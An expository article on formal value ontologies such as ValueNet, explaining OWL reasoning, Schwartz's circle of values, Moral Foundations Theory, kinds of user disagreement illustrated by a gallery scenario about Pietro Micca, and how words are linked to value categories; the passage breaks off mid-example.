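# Formal ontologies of human values and how AI systems can use them to reason about value conflicts between users

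## Ontologies, theories of values and users who disagree

A value ontology describes human values and the relations between them in a language formal enough for a computer program to draw conclusions from the description. Its builders usually take an existing list of values from psychology, record which values go together and which conflict, and then connect words, events and people to those values.

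An AI system such as an assistant or a museum guide has many users, who do not all want the same things. With a value ontology, the system could in principle work out which values two disagreeing users appeal to and how those values relate. Researchers differ on how far this works. Some would let the people concerned list the values themselves, some prefer to represent rankings and arguments, and some would leave the matter to trained language models.

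Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, define basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide the life of a person or group. De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022), in *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology*, borrow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's distinction between values and obligations. Obligations bind people because of their position and past commitments, while values concern what would be good, or at least better than the alternative. For example, a nurse on duty has an obligation to answer the call bell. Her belief that comfort matters more than efficiency is a value, and a colleague with the same duties may rank the two the other way round.

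### What an ontology is

*Ethics in the Flesh* (De Giorgis, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the formal representation of moral values, adopts the computer scientist Tom Gruber's definition of an ontology. Gruber says an ontology defines the basic terms for modelling a domain. These are typically classes, attributes and relations, each with a meaning and constraints on its consistent use. A working example needs only five lines (Anna and the class Conserver are invented).

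```
1  Classes:   Person, Value, ConservationValue, Conserver
2  Relation:  holds (from a Person to a Value)
3  Instance:  ObeyingTheLaw is a ConservationValue
4  Fact:      Anna holds ObeyingTheLaw
5  Axiom:     whoever holds some ConservationValue is a Conserver
```

A class is a kind of thing, an instance is one particular thing, and a relation links one instance to another. An axiom is a statement that the program takes as true. The program, called a reasoner, derives whatever follows logically from the axioms and the facts. Here, lines 3 and 4 imply that Anna holds at least one conservation value. Under line 5, anyone who holds such a value is a Conserver, so the reasoner adds a sixth statement, "Anna is a Conserver".

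The reasoner also adds that Anna is a Person. No line states this, but line 2 restricts the left-hand side of "holds" to persons, and a reasoner uses such a restriction to draw conclusions rather than to catch mistakes. If someone had mistakenly entered that a toaster holds ObeyingTheLaw, the reasoner would have concluded that the toaster is a Person. It would detect the error only if the ontology also had an axiom that no appliance is a person and the toaster's entry marked it as an appliance.

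The usual language for this is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. In OWL, line 5 is written roughly as `(holds some ConservationValue) SubClassOf Conserver`. The word "some" means "at least one", and "only" means "nothing except". The usual form of OWL covers a part of logic small enough that a reasoner always reaches an answer eventually, though perhaps slowly. This limit makes some things awkward to express, such as degrees of commitment, which need a workaround.

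Ontologies are often paired with a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a network whose nodes stand for things and whose labelled edges stand for relations. A single edge can record that Santiago is the capital of Chile, but stating that all capitals are cities takes an ontology or a set of rules, because the statement also covers capitals that nobody has entered yet. From the two statements together, a program can infer that Santiago is a city. Usage of the terms "ontology" and "knowledge graph" varies. De Giorgis calls the data model the ontology and the data the knowledge graph, so in the example above, lines 1, 2 and 5 would belong to the ontology and lines 3 and 4 to the graph.

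An OWL reasoner works on the open-world assumption, so it treats a statement that is neither given nor implied as unknown, not false. This surprises people who know ordinary databases. A traveller who sees no nine o'clock train to Turin on a station's departure board concludes that there is none, but an OWL reasoner would not. Hogan and colleagues' running example of an imaginary tourist board in Chile shows why this can be sensible. The board's graph represents incomplete information by leaving out edges, so it has no start date for one food-truck festival, and no one would infer from this that the festival never starts.

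The same goes for values. The five lines contain nothing about whether Anna cares about pleasure, so the reasoner can derive neither yes nor no. If a second user, Ben, has an empty record, it does not follow that he disagrees with Anna about the law or anything else. The reasoner can derive a "no" only if somebody enters a denial or an axiom that implies one. If Anna holds Thrift and Ben holds Frugality, OWL leaves open whether these are two values or one value under two labels until someone settles it.

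New facts never cancel an earlier conclusion. Once the reasoner has inferred that "Anna is a Conserver", no further fact about Anna will make it withdraw that conclusion, though a new fact can produce a contradiction. This works better for geography than for people, who may hold to a value in one setting and set it aside in another.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published his theory of basic values in 1992. He proposed ten values and expected to find them in every society because, he argued, all people have to cope with the same three requirements: their needs as biological organisms, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. In 2012 Schwartz and an international team divided the same range of values into nineteen narrower ones.

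| Group | Value in 1992 | Its goal | Narrower values in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | No division |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | No division |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | No division |
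| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | No division |
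| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The other two of the nineteen values lie on borders between groups. Face, the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, lies between power and security. Humility, a sense of one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things, lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Earlier questionnaires already covered humility unintentionally, because several of the items meant to measure tradition were about modesty, which the definition of tradition does not mention.

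The four groups form two axes. The first runs from openness to change to conservation. Openness to change is readiness for new ideas, actions and experiences, while conservation covers order, self-restriction and avoiding change. The second runs from self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, to self-transcendence, which means going beyond those interests for the sake of others.

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle according to which ones a person can serve with the same decision. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, so those two are neighbours. It serves self-direction at the expense of conformity, so those two lie far apart. The order also depends on whose outcomes a value concerns, with a personal focus (outcomes for oneself) on one side of the circle and a social focus (outcomes for others or for institutions)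 on the other. Schwartz later added two further grounds, anxiety and growth, which divide the circle into upper and lower halves instead. Values in the upper half express growth and motivate people more when they are free of anxiety, while values in the lower half protect the self against threat.

This conflict applies to acts. In i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022), Schwartz grants that people can and do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A tax inspector can keep every rule at work and go paragliding at the weekend. If an ontologist defined "opposed" to mean that no one can hold both values, adding this inspector to the ontology would produce a contradiction, from which any statement logically follows. Still, Schwartz (2022) regards conflicts such as power against universalism, or tradition against hedonism, as close to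 universal in human experience.

Two warnings come from Schwartz's own side. The circle is a continuum, like the colour wheel, and in 1992 he called his division of it into ten "arbitrary". Researchers may work with nineteen values, ten, four, or even two broad halves, depending on their purpose. An ontology, by contrast, needs named classes, and so it has to draw lines where Schwartz sees a gradient. The second warning stands in a footnote to the 2012 paper: the distances between values around the circle may be unequal, so two values that face each other in the drawing are probably antagonistic but not necessarily the pair in strongest conflict. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, who train classifiers to find the nineteen values in news articles and political manifestos, keep the hedge and write only that values on opposite sides tend to conflict. (In the 2012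 study, data from 6,059 people in ten countries largely supported the predicted order. Whether opposed values conflict within and between actual people is a separate question.)

### Moral Foundations Theory

The second theory that ontology builders draw on starts from moral judgement rather than from goals in life. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed it to explain why moralities differ so much between cultures yet share recurring themes. They propose that people everywhere have several innate sensitivities, called moral foundations, and that each culture builds its own virtues and institutions on them. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, compares these foundations to taste receptors, since every cuisine has to please the same ones. The theory describes how people make moral judgements, not how they should make them.

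Each foundation is a pair, made of a value and its violation.

| Value and violation | What people feel or do | Origin the theory assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Care / Harm | Compassion for the vulnerable and the suffering | Attachment and empathy |
| Fairness / Cheating | Watching whether people get what they deserve; shunning cheats | Reciprocal altruism |
| Loyalty / Betrayal | Keeping track of who is "us"; hatred of traitors | Life in clans and tribes |
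| Authority / Subversion | Respect for order and rank; dislike of those who undermine it | Hierarchies among primates |
| Sanctity / Degradation | A sense that some things are pure and need protection | Disgust |
| Liberty / Oppression | Resentment of restrictions; banding together against bullies | Solidarity, set against unjustified violence and restriction |

The list of foundations could still change. In 2023 the psychologists behind the theory split Fairness into Equality (the same treatment and outcome for everyone) and Proportionality (reward according to contribution). They still treat Liberty as a good candidate rather than an established foundation. De Giorgis and colleagues wrote a year before that revision and used the six pairs in the table.

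De Giorgis and colleagues point out that the two theories contain different kinds of opposition, though a program could easily store both under one relation. On Schwartz's circle, the opposition is between two motives that are both worth having, such as security and adventure, and many people defend each. In Moral Foundations Theory, the opposition is between a value and its violation, so Harm is what Care forbids rather than a competing ideal that people defend.

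Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of values describe the same disagreement differently. For example, one user might object to a seat-belt law because the state has no business telling drivers what to do, and another might reply that the law saves lives. In moral foundations terms, the objector sees Oppression and the defender sees Care, which are not a pair, since the theory opposes Oppression to Liberty and Care to Harm. De Giorgis and colleagues note that a single event can evoke several values and violations at once. On Schwartz's circle, the same disagreement might be between self-direction and societal security, which lie in opposed groups. A program that has only the six moral foundations pairs can match each violation to its value, but it needs something more to relate the two users to each other.

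### How users disagree

Opposition between two categories differs from disagreement between two people. Suppose the council in Anna and Ben's town proposes to install cameras in the park, and Anna supports the proposal but Ben opposes it. At least three different disagreements could explain their positions.

Anna and Ben may rank the same values differently. Both want to be safe and free from surveillance, but Anna ranks security (*S*) above freedom (*F*), written *S* ≻ *F*, while Ben ranks them the other way (*F* ≻ *S*). A store of facts that records only which values each person holds would have the same two entries for both and would not show their disagreement. The definition of values as goals that vary in importance already includes this ordering, and an ontology has to represent it to be useful for reasoning about such disagreements.

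Two users may also interpret the same value differently. Anna and Ben both put security first, but Anna means order in the town at large and Ben means his own safety, which he thinks a camera with a leaky database would endanger. Such differences can affect opinion. Schwartz and colleagues report research by Michele Vecchione and others in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all. A program can register such a difference only if its categories are fine enough. Anna and Ben share a value under the ten-value list of 1992 but not under the nineteen-value list of 2012, which separates societal from personal security. The split of Fairness likewise distinguishes two colleagues who both demand a fair bonus scheme, one thinking of equal shares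 and the other of merit. But no list is fine enough to capture every difference in interpretation.

Finally, they may differ about facts. Anna and Ben agree on what security means and how much it matters, but Anna believes that cameras reduce crime and Ben believes that they only move it to the next street. This is not a value conflict, because Anna and Ben hold the same values and rank them the same way.

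The distinction matters because each type of disagreement calls for a different response. Crime figures might bring Anna and Ben closer to agreement if they differ about what cameras do, but will probably help little if they rank freedom and security differently. A clarifying question ("safety for whom?") helps only when the word is ambiguous. A program cannot identify the type of disagreement from their positions alone, because one is for and the other against in all three cases. Real disputes may also combine types. Ben could care more about freedom and also doubt the statistics.

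### The painting of Pietro Micca

De Giorgis and colleagues devised a small case to test ValueNet, their modular ontology of moral and social values, which we will use as the common example from here on. Two visitors to an art gallery, UserA and UserB, are looking at a painting by Andrea Gastaldi that shows Pietro Micca just before he sets fire to a mine, turning his last thoughts to God and his country. The scenario describes Micca as an Italian patriot who gave his life to blow up a tunnel that enemy soldiers were invading, helping to save the future Italian state.

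In the version for Schwartz's theory, one visitor, UserA, is proud of what Micca did and shares his value of patriotism. The other, UserB, considers self-preservation more important than sacrificing one's life to defend the country. The visitors' views differ slightly in the version for Moral Foundations Theory. UserA focuses on the result of the act, the liberty of Italy, while UserB holds that Micca's life mattered more than any victory in war and that it is useless to sacrifice oneself for any country.

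The historical Micca was a bricklayer and a soldier of the Duchy of Savoy who worked in the tunnels under the citadel of Turin when a Franco-Spanish army besieged the city in 1706. On the night of 29 August, French grenadiers broke into the upper level. Micca and a comrade barred a door, then Micca sent the comrade away and lit a very short fuse to two barrels of gunpowder (the scenario has dynamite, which did not exist yet). The explosion stopped the attack and killed him. Italy was unified about a century and a half after the siege, shortly after Gastaldi painted Micca in 1858.

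Count Giuseppe Solaro della Margherita, who commanded the garrison, held that Micca had misjudged the speed of the fuse and had not meant to die. A visitor who believed the count could share all of UserA's values and still not admire the deed as a heroic sacrifice. The scenario does not raise this possibility, and both users accept the deed as the painting presents it. In the version for Schwartz's theory, UserB does not deny that patriotism is a value, and UserA does not claim that staying alive is unimportant.

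## Building an ontology from psychological theories

De Giorgis and colleagues took two theories developed by psychologists and rewrote them in OWL, so that a reasoner could place UserA's patriotism and UserB's self-preservation in categories with known relations. Work on the resulting ontology, ValueNet, began in SPICE, a European Union project on cultural heritage. *Exploring Values in Museum Artifacts in the SPICE project* (Kadastik, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) describes a reasoning tool from the same project that applies the values of Moral Foundations Theory to museum objects.

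### Reasons for starting from psychology

In his thesis, De Giorgis explains that he chose Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory because both are central to current psychology and are meant to describe people everywhere. Researchers have also tested both with questionnaires and used them to build programs that label text. The tests of Schwartz's theory cover 82 countries. Newly invented categories would lack this evidence. However, the evidence supports only the categories, not their translation into OWL. If a survey shows that people who care about rules also tend to care about safety, an ontologist still has to decide which axiom to write.

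ValueNet has a small core module with general terms such as Value, and a separate module for each theory that builds on the core. A developer can load one theory or several and query them with the same terms, while each theory keeps its own categories. This is useful because theories can define the same value differently. In Moral Foundations Theory, Fairness is paired with Cheating. De Giorgis's thesis adds a module for Moral Molecules, Oliver Curry's theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. In that theory, Fairness concerns the division of disputed resources and its opposite is Unfairness, while Cheating is a failure of Reciprocity. A developer who merged the theories into one list would have to pick one of these accounts. With separate modules, a program can classify a complaint about cheating under fairness in one theory and under reciprocity in the other.

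People can also trace each conclusion to the axioms and facts it follows from. If the program puts UserA's patriotism under Security, a curator who disagrees can find the entry responsible and change it. However, the reasoning looks just as orderly when the conclusion is wrong.

De Giorgis found only one earlier attempt to build an ontology of values. *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (Debellis, 2019) starts from the hypothesis that people have an innate faculty for moral reasoning, like the language faculty that Noam Chomsky proposed. The OWL ontology represents choices under the golden rule, utilitarianism and Moral Foundations Theory. It also contains forty scenarios from the literature, such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

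De Giorgis decided not to reuse Debellis's ontology. It has no link to a foundational ontology, which defines the most general kinds of things, such as objects and events. Its class MoralValue has subclasses including Evil, Fair, Utility and Truth, with no notes on which theory each comes from. Since Truth is a noun and Fair an adjective, De Giorgis could not tell whether Fair stands for fairness, for the quality of being fair or for a fair person. The ontology is also a single structure, with no separate modules to import.

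These complaints are mostly about structure and documentation. They don't address Debellis's aim, which was to represent how people arrive at moral choices. He reports that even stating what utilitarianism maximises was difficult. ValueNet does not represent how people make these choices, so a program can use it to classify the values in a situation but not to work out what anyone ought to do.

### A value as a description

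De Giorgis and colleagues treat each value as a frame, the linguist Charles Fillmore's term for a schematic type of situation with roles. For example, the frame for feeling ashamed requires an emotion and a person who feels it. The emotion's intensity is an optional role, and its duration is external to the frame. Frames suit values because a value appears in particular situations but isn't limited to any one of them.

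For the formal version, they use a pattern from Gangemi and Mika's *Understanding the Semantic Web through Descriptions and Situations* (2003), which aimed to help ontologies handle knowledge that depends on context. A description is a scheme with roles, and a situation is a set of entities that someone views through such a scheme. If the entities fit the roles, the situation satisfies the description. In an example from *Sandra* (2024), a paper about a reasoner of that name, Bob, a company called ENCOM and a laptop together satisfy the description of buying, with Bob as the consumer, ENCOM as the business and the laptop as the item. They also satisfy the description of winning a contest. *Semantic Data for Humanities and Social Sciences (SDHSS)* (2024) says the pattern is about agents' different perspectives on the same events, and the two visitors in the gallery have such perspectives.

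A simplified description of Harm might have only two roles, a victim and a cause of injury. In the events of the night of 29 August 1706, Micca is the victim and the explosion is the cause. A description of Liberty might have roles for a liberator, a threat and a community that stays free, with Micca as the liberator. The ontology can include both interpretations without specifying which is correct.

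*Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) and *Sandra* define "satisfies" differently. *Explainable Moral Values* requires every role in the description to be filled by something in the situation, while *Sandra* requires every entity in the situation to fit some role. If nobody knew what had killed Micca, the cause role would be empty, so the situation would fail the first definition but pass the second. If the cause were known but the record included the comrade whom Micca sent away, and Harm had no role for a survivor, the results would be reversed. Lazzari and colleagues nevertheless use the Sandra reasoner, which computes a probability that a situation satisfies each description. In practice, this reduces the difference between the definitions but does not remove it.

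De Giorgis and colleagues also aligned ValueNet to DOLCE, a widely used foundational ontology, which means that they placed their own general classes under DOLCE's. They use the version that Gangemi made by simplifying and extending DOLCE and combining it with descriptions and situations (Gangemi, in *DOLCE+DnS Ultralite*, describes it in these terms). De Giorgis traces Harm upwards as follows:

```
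Harm               is an instance of   MFT_Value
MFT_Value          is a subclass of    Value
Value              is a subclass of    ConceptualFrame
ConceptualFrame    is a subclass of    Description
Description        is a subclass of    SocialObject
```

Aligning ValueNet with DOLCE lets a developer combine it with other ontologies that use DOLCE's classes in the same sense. It also commits ValueNet to treating values as social objects, which exist because communities recognise them. This view is in tension with Moral Foundations Theory, which treats the foundations as innate, although a community's description of an innate sensitivity could still be a social product.

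Harm is an instance in the chain, but Liberty is a class in the 2022 paper, where the liberty of Italy is an instance of it. OWL allows the same name for an instance and a class, but a reasoner then treats the two uses as separate things. A fact about Liberty as an instance therefore does not carry over to the members of Liberty as a class.

### Recognition, appraisal and commitment

The core module has three types of situation that involve a value. In a recognition, someone notes that a value is present in a context. In an appraisal, someone judges a situation in light of a value. In a commitment, someone is committed to a value. Each type has necessary, optional and external roles, so an editor can enter a bare record or a detailed one.

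De Giorgis and colleagues use commitment, recognition and appraisal to model the painting. Micca's act is a commitment. The two visitors, UserA and UserB, each interpret the act, so the commitment is nested inside two recognitions. Each visitor's view of whether the act was desirable is an appraisal.

With this arrangement, a program can distinguish recognising a value from holding it. A historian can write that Micca died for his country without thinking that anyone should, and an editor would record her remark only as a recognition. UserB can recognise Micca's patriotism and still judge the act a waste. If the ontology had only the relation "holds" from the five-line example, an editor would have to leave out UserB's recognition of patriotism or record patriotism as a value that UserB holds.

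### Schwartz's circle in axioms

De Giorgis and colleagues based the Schwartz module on a 2019 version of Schwartz's circle of values, which has several rings. They made two classes for attitudes, two for focus, four for the value groups, twelve for intermediate clusters and nineteen for the individual values.

The two attitudes, growth (proactive) and self-protection (reactive), correspond to the upper and lower halves of Schwartz's circle. The focus is personal or social, as in his theory. Two properties (OWL's name for relations), *attitude* and *focus*, link a value situation to these classes. The paper gives one axiom for each of the four groups. The table uses shortened names for the attitudes and focuses, and each axiom begins with the group's name and "SubClassOf".

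| Group | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | `(attitude some SelfProtection) and (attitude only SelfProtection) and ((focus some Personal) or (focus some Social))` | Every conservation situation has a self-protective attitude and no other. Its focus is personal, social or both. |
| Openness to change | `(attitude some Growth) and (attitude only Growth) and (focus some Personal) and (focus only Personal)` | Every openness situation has a growth attitude and no other, and a personal focus and no other. |
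| Self-enhancement | `((attitude some Growth) or (attitude some SelfProtection)) and (focus some Personal) and (focus only Personal)` | Every self-enhancement situation has a growth attitude, a self-protective one or both. Its focus is personal and nothing else. |
| Self-transcendence | `(attitude some Growth) and (attitude only Growth) and (focus some Social) and (focus only Social)` | Every self-transcendence situation has a growth attitude and no other, and a social focus and no other. |

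The axioms use both "some" and "only" because "attitude only Growth" is also true of a situation with no attitude, since nothing in it breaks the rule. Adding "attitude some Growth" guarantees at least one. Two axioms use "or" because the rings of the circle are offset. The border between personal and social focus runs through Conservation, and the border between the two attitudes runs through Self-Enhancement.

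"SubClassOf" works in one direction only. If an editor classifies a situation as Openness to Change, the reasoner infers a growth attitude and a personal focus, but it does not infer Openness to Change from that attitude and focus. The axioms have to be one-way because any situation that meets the conditions for Openness to Change also meets those for Self-Enhancement. If De Giorgis and colleagues had written them as two-way definitions, the reasoner would have classified every wish for novelty as self-enhancement. Attitude and focus therefore describe the four groups but don't fully distinguish them, so someone has to assign each of the nineteen values to its group by hand.

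The printed axioms alone also do not make the two attitudes incompatible. A reasoner would find a contradiction between "only Growth" and "some SelfProtection" only if there were another axiom that no attitude is both, and the paper prints none.

Two further properties record opposition. *OpposingFocus* relates a value to the focus on the other side, so the opposing focus of a value with a personal focus is social. *OpposingValueMotivation* relates each group to the group diagonally across the circle. De Giorgis and colleagues describe these axioms in words, and for Conservation the description amounts to this:

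```
Conservation  EquivalentTo
    (opposingValueMotivation some OpennessToChange)
    and (opposingValueMotivation only OpennessToChange)
```

"EquivalentTo" works in both directions. Every conservation situation has an opposing motivation in Openness to Change and none outside it, and anything that meets this condition is a conservation situation. A reasoner can rarely use the second direction to classify something as a conservation situation, because under the open-world assumption it cannot infer that there are no other opposing motivations just because none are listed.

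The opposition holds between whole groups, and the narrower values inherit it. Conformity and societal security both belong to Conservation, so each has an opposing value somewhere in Openness to Change. The axiom does not specify which value or how strong the conflict is. It also does not reflect Schwartz's caution that the distances around the circle may be unequal.

The module also has a property for stating that one value is more important than another across cultures. Schwartz has found evidence for such a common order. The module's published list of properties has no equivalent for one person's ranking, so UserB's claim that self-preservation matters more than patriotism has to be recorded as part of an appraisal or left out of the ontology.

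### Pairs of values and violations

The module for Moral Foundations Theory needs far fewer axioms, because the theory has no circle, attitudes or focuses. Its main class is DyadicOpposition, the class of pairs such as Care and Harm. The central axiom is roughly:

```
DyadicOpposition  SubClassOf
    (hasComponent exactly 1 Value) and (hasComponent exactly 1 Violation)
```

Every pair has exactly one value and one violation as components. The reasoner uses this restriction to draw conclusions, not to block mistakes. Suppose an editor records both Fairness and Equality as the value in a single pair. OWL allows two names for one thing, so the reasoner infers that they are the same value. It reports a contradiction only if another axiom states that they differ. If an editor enters a pair with a value but no violation, the reasoner infers that the pair has a violation the editor didn't name.

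The property *opposedTo* links a value to its violation. It is symmetric, so once an editor enters that Care is opposed to Harm, the reasoner adds that Harm is opposed to Care. The property *violates* links a violation to a norm. For example, Harm could violate a rule against injuring people.

De Giorgis observes that Cheating covers only part of what violates fairness. His example is racism, which people condemn as unfair although few would call it cheating, and he thinks "not Fairness" would be a more exact label. He also represents the division of Fairness into Equality and Proportionality by making both subclasses of Fairness. Both therefore have Cheating as their opposite, and his description of the module includes no opposition between them. The colleagues who disagree over whether the bonus scheme should reward equally or by merit would both appear on the side of Fairness.

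### What the ontology is designed to answer

Ontology builders often state their goals as competency questions, which the finished ontology should be able to answer. The 2022 paper lists these questions for the two theories, and De Giorgis's thesis adds those for the core module.

- **Core module:** Which theories does the ontology include? Is a given value situation an appraisal or a commitment, for example?
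- **Schwartz module:** Is a given entity an instance of some value in Schwartz's theory? Which values have a social focus, and which a personal one? What is the opposing focus of a value? What is its attitude? What is its opposing value motivation?
- **Moral foundations module:** Is a given entity an instance of some value in Moral Foundations Theory? What is the value opposed to it? Is there a value in a given sentence? Which values does a word or sentence activate?

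Answering the last two questions requires both the theory and a store of triggers, which are the word senses and other entities that evoke a value category.

None of the eleven questions is about what a particular person values most, or whether and why two people disagree. De Giorgis and colleagues tested the modules on the gallery scenario by answering questions from the lists for the two theories. The answers show how the visitors' values relate within each theory. To explain the visitors' disagreement, a program has to link those relations to the individual visitors.

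### Criticism and later work

De Giorgis and colleagues rely most heavily on Schwartz's theory, but they report the criticism that he fixed the number and classification of values before running studies to validate them. A questionnaire designed this way can show whether answers fall into the predicted pattern, but it is unlikely to reveal a value that none of its items cover. The data from the 82 countries are therefore better evidence for how the values are arranged than for whether the list is complete. The data have still influenced the list somewhat, for example by leading to the separation of humility from tradition.

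De Giorgis adds that critics have accused theories such as Schwartz's of a Western bias. He thinks Moral Foundations Theory avoids this because its pairs are general and each culture decides what counts as fair or harmful. This generality makes the pairs easier to apply everywhere but leaves most of their content to be filled in. His thesis supplements both theories with more than 200 "folk values", such as punctuality and frugality, taken from lists on the web.

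In *A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time*, Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues (2023) study how people perceive the values in Greek tragedies, early scientific texts and fairy tales. They call ValueNet an important foundation, but object that its builders do not address differing perceptions of values. They also argue that formal models of this kind assume an "absolutist epistemology", in which knowledge is universal and only needs to be recorded.

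The objection seems too strong for the core module, where every recognition has an agent and two agents can read the same event differently. It is more convincing for the theory modules, which place patriotism under societal security for every visitor, whether they saw Gastaldi's painting in 1858 or see it today. Ruskov and colleagues instead tie each link between a term and a value to a time and place, and record who made the link. This takes much more data, because someone has to collect the perceptions.

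De Giorgis and Damiano have published the moral foundations module at a permanent web address. There, as in the paper, they describe violations as possible "negative values". On his website, De Giorgis lists Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory and Moral Molecules among the theories in the ontology.

In 2024, Lazzari and colleagues used the moral foundations module to determine which value descriptions a sentence satisfies, a more demanding task than the gallery scenario. They needed roles from existing frames, but these were available for only ten of the twelve values and violations. They left out Liberty and Betrayal, so their system could not represent the value that UserA sees in Micca's act.

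Lazzari and colleagues had a language model, Mistral-7B, write 10,000 sentences and label the roles in them. The prompt for each sentence contained three examples that expressed one particular value, but it never mentioned values. After removing faulty output, they had 6,844 sentences. Only 30% of these satisfied the description of the value in their examples better than any other value's description. The researchers attribute this to the many roles that the descriptions share, such as Agent and Action, which fit almost any event. This explanation is hard to check against the paper's figures. The ten descriptions average 51 roles each, or about 510 in total, but the paper gives 513 distinct roles. That would leave almost no room for sharing unless the count includes roles from elsewhere.

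The 30% is also an imperfect measure of the ontology's accuracy, because no person checked which value each sentence expressed and the language model may have drifted away from its examples. The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers to predict which value the examples had expressed. The best classifier reached 50% accuracy with the reasoner's output alone, 49% with word statistics alone, and 62% with both, so the reasoner's output carried information that the word statistics lacked.

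Some of the overlaps seem inconsistent with a theory of opposed pairs. Sentences that satisfied Care also tended to satisfy Degradation and Subversion. Lazzari and colleagues suggest that people may express these two violations as a lack of care, or that ValueNet's categories are too coarse. They recommend refining the ontology, for instance by representing conflicting perspectives on the same value.

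## How words are linked to value categories

ValueNet's axioms relate value categories to one another, but people state their views in words. If UserA praises Micca's patriotism, the ontology must link the word "patriotism" to one of the nineteen values before a program can place the remark on Schwartz's circle. De Giorgis and colleagues make these links with triggers, which can be word senses, frames or factual entries. They began with MFTriggers, a module for Moral Foundations Theory, and in his thesis De Giorgis added a similar module for Schwartz's theory.

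### Frames and the Framester hub

ValueNet uses frames to model values and to connect words to them. Fillmore argued that people understand a word only if they know the kind of situation it comes from. In an example from Lazzari and colleagues, "victim" makes sense only if someone has been harmed. Two words can therefore be related without being synonyms if they evoke the same frame. This helps in finding values, since people seldom name the value they appeal to. For example, a visitor who calls Micca a victim has brought up harm without using the word "harm".

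The frames and word senses come from Framester, a hub that joins existing dictionaries and databases into one knowledge graph. Its main parts are:

| Resource | What it contains |
|---|---|
| FrameNet | Frames with their roles, and the words that evoke them. Cooking, for instance, involves a cook, food, usually a container and a source of heat. |
| WordNet | Word senses in sets of near-synonyms, such as "happiness", "joy" and "bliss" |
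| VerbNet | English verbs, with the roles of the people and things involved |
| ConceptNet | Everyday relations between concepts, such as what causes what and what people use a thing for |
| DBpedia | Facts extracted from Wikipedia and related projects |
| BabelNet | Words for the same meaning in more than 270 languages |

Framester links these resources formally, so a program can start from a word, find its senses and the frames they evoke, and collect all the other words that evoke the same frames. But each resource was built for its own purpose, and errors accumulate over several links. Framester therefore includes a reliability score from 1 to 5, and De Giorgis recommends using only links that score at least 4.

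### Collecting triggers for "risk"

De Giorgis fills the trigger modules with a semi-automatic workflow called QUOKKA. De Giorgis and Gangemi (2023), in *That's All Folks*, demonstrate it on Risk, which is not a category in either theory but one of the folk values that they collected from the web. Two of the web lists include it and describe it as a readiness to follow one's gut and accept possible failure for the chance of a big reward. The workflow runs roughly as follows:

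1. A person chooses the starting words, in this case "risk".
2. A query collects every frame that any sense of "risk" evokes: RiskySituation, RunRisk, BeingAtRisk, Daring and Endangering.
3. A person decides which of these frames evoke the value and discards the rest.
4. Another query collects the word senses that evoke the chosen frames, including senses of the verbs "risk", "gamble" and "venture", and then the matching verbs in VerbNet.
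5. In parallel, the workflow follows ConceptNet's relations from "risk" to factual entries, such as DBpedia's entry on risk and Wiktionary's entries for "risky" and "risktaker".
6. A last query adds entities that Framester lists as close matches for the chosen frames.

The choice in step 3 matters because Daring covers people who seek out risks, while BeingAtRisk covers people who are exposed to them. Only Daring fits the description on the web lists. De Giorgis and Gangemi kept RiskySituation, which covers both. They also count the adjective "dangerous" as a trigger of Risk, even though people mostly use it as a warning.

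Step 4 assumes that if a word evokes a frame and the frame evokes a value, the word also evokes the value. This produces large modules with little manual work, but a doubtful choice of frame affects a whole group of words. For example, De Giorgis selected Revenge as one of the frames for Fairness because the dictionary he started from lists "revenge" under fairness. He explains this by the idea of an eye for an eye. As a result, the word senses that evoke Revenge also count as triggers of Fairness.

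That dictionary is the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, a word list compiled for research on the theory. It has fewer than 50 words for Betrayal and more than 300 each for Harm and Authority. The workflow made the differences far larger:

| Value or violation | Frames | WordNet senses |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 12 | 4,978 |
| Harm | 21 | 2,211 |
| Care | 6 | 795 |
| Sanctity | 7 | 498 |
| Fairness | 11 | 493 |
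| Cheating | 9 | 458 |
| Loyalty | 4 | 416 |
| Subversion | 4 | 371 |
| Degradation | 7 | 189 |
| Oppression | 3 | 111 |
| Liberty | 0 | 32 |
| Betrayal | 0 | 27 |

De Giorgis found no suitable frame for Liberty or Betrayal, so step 4 had nothing to expand for them. Lazzari and colleagues later had to leave out these two categories. If the two visitors argued about the painting in their own words, a program would have about 150 times as many word senses for recognising an appeal to authority as for UserA's appeal to liberty. The practical disadvantage may be smaller, since many of the authority senses are rare in conversation.

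### From a sentence to its values

To find values in a sentence, De Giorgis and colleagues first pass it to FRED, a program that converts text into a knowledge graph using both statistical methods and rules. FRED identifies each word's sense, the frames the words evoke, who plays which role and which things have DBpedia entries. Their example is "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship."

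The detector then takes every node and every edge of the graph and checks whether MFTriggers lists it as a trigger. In this sentence, two entries match:

```
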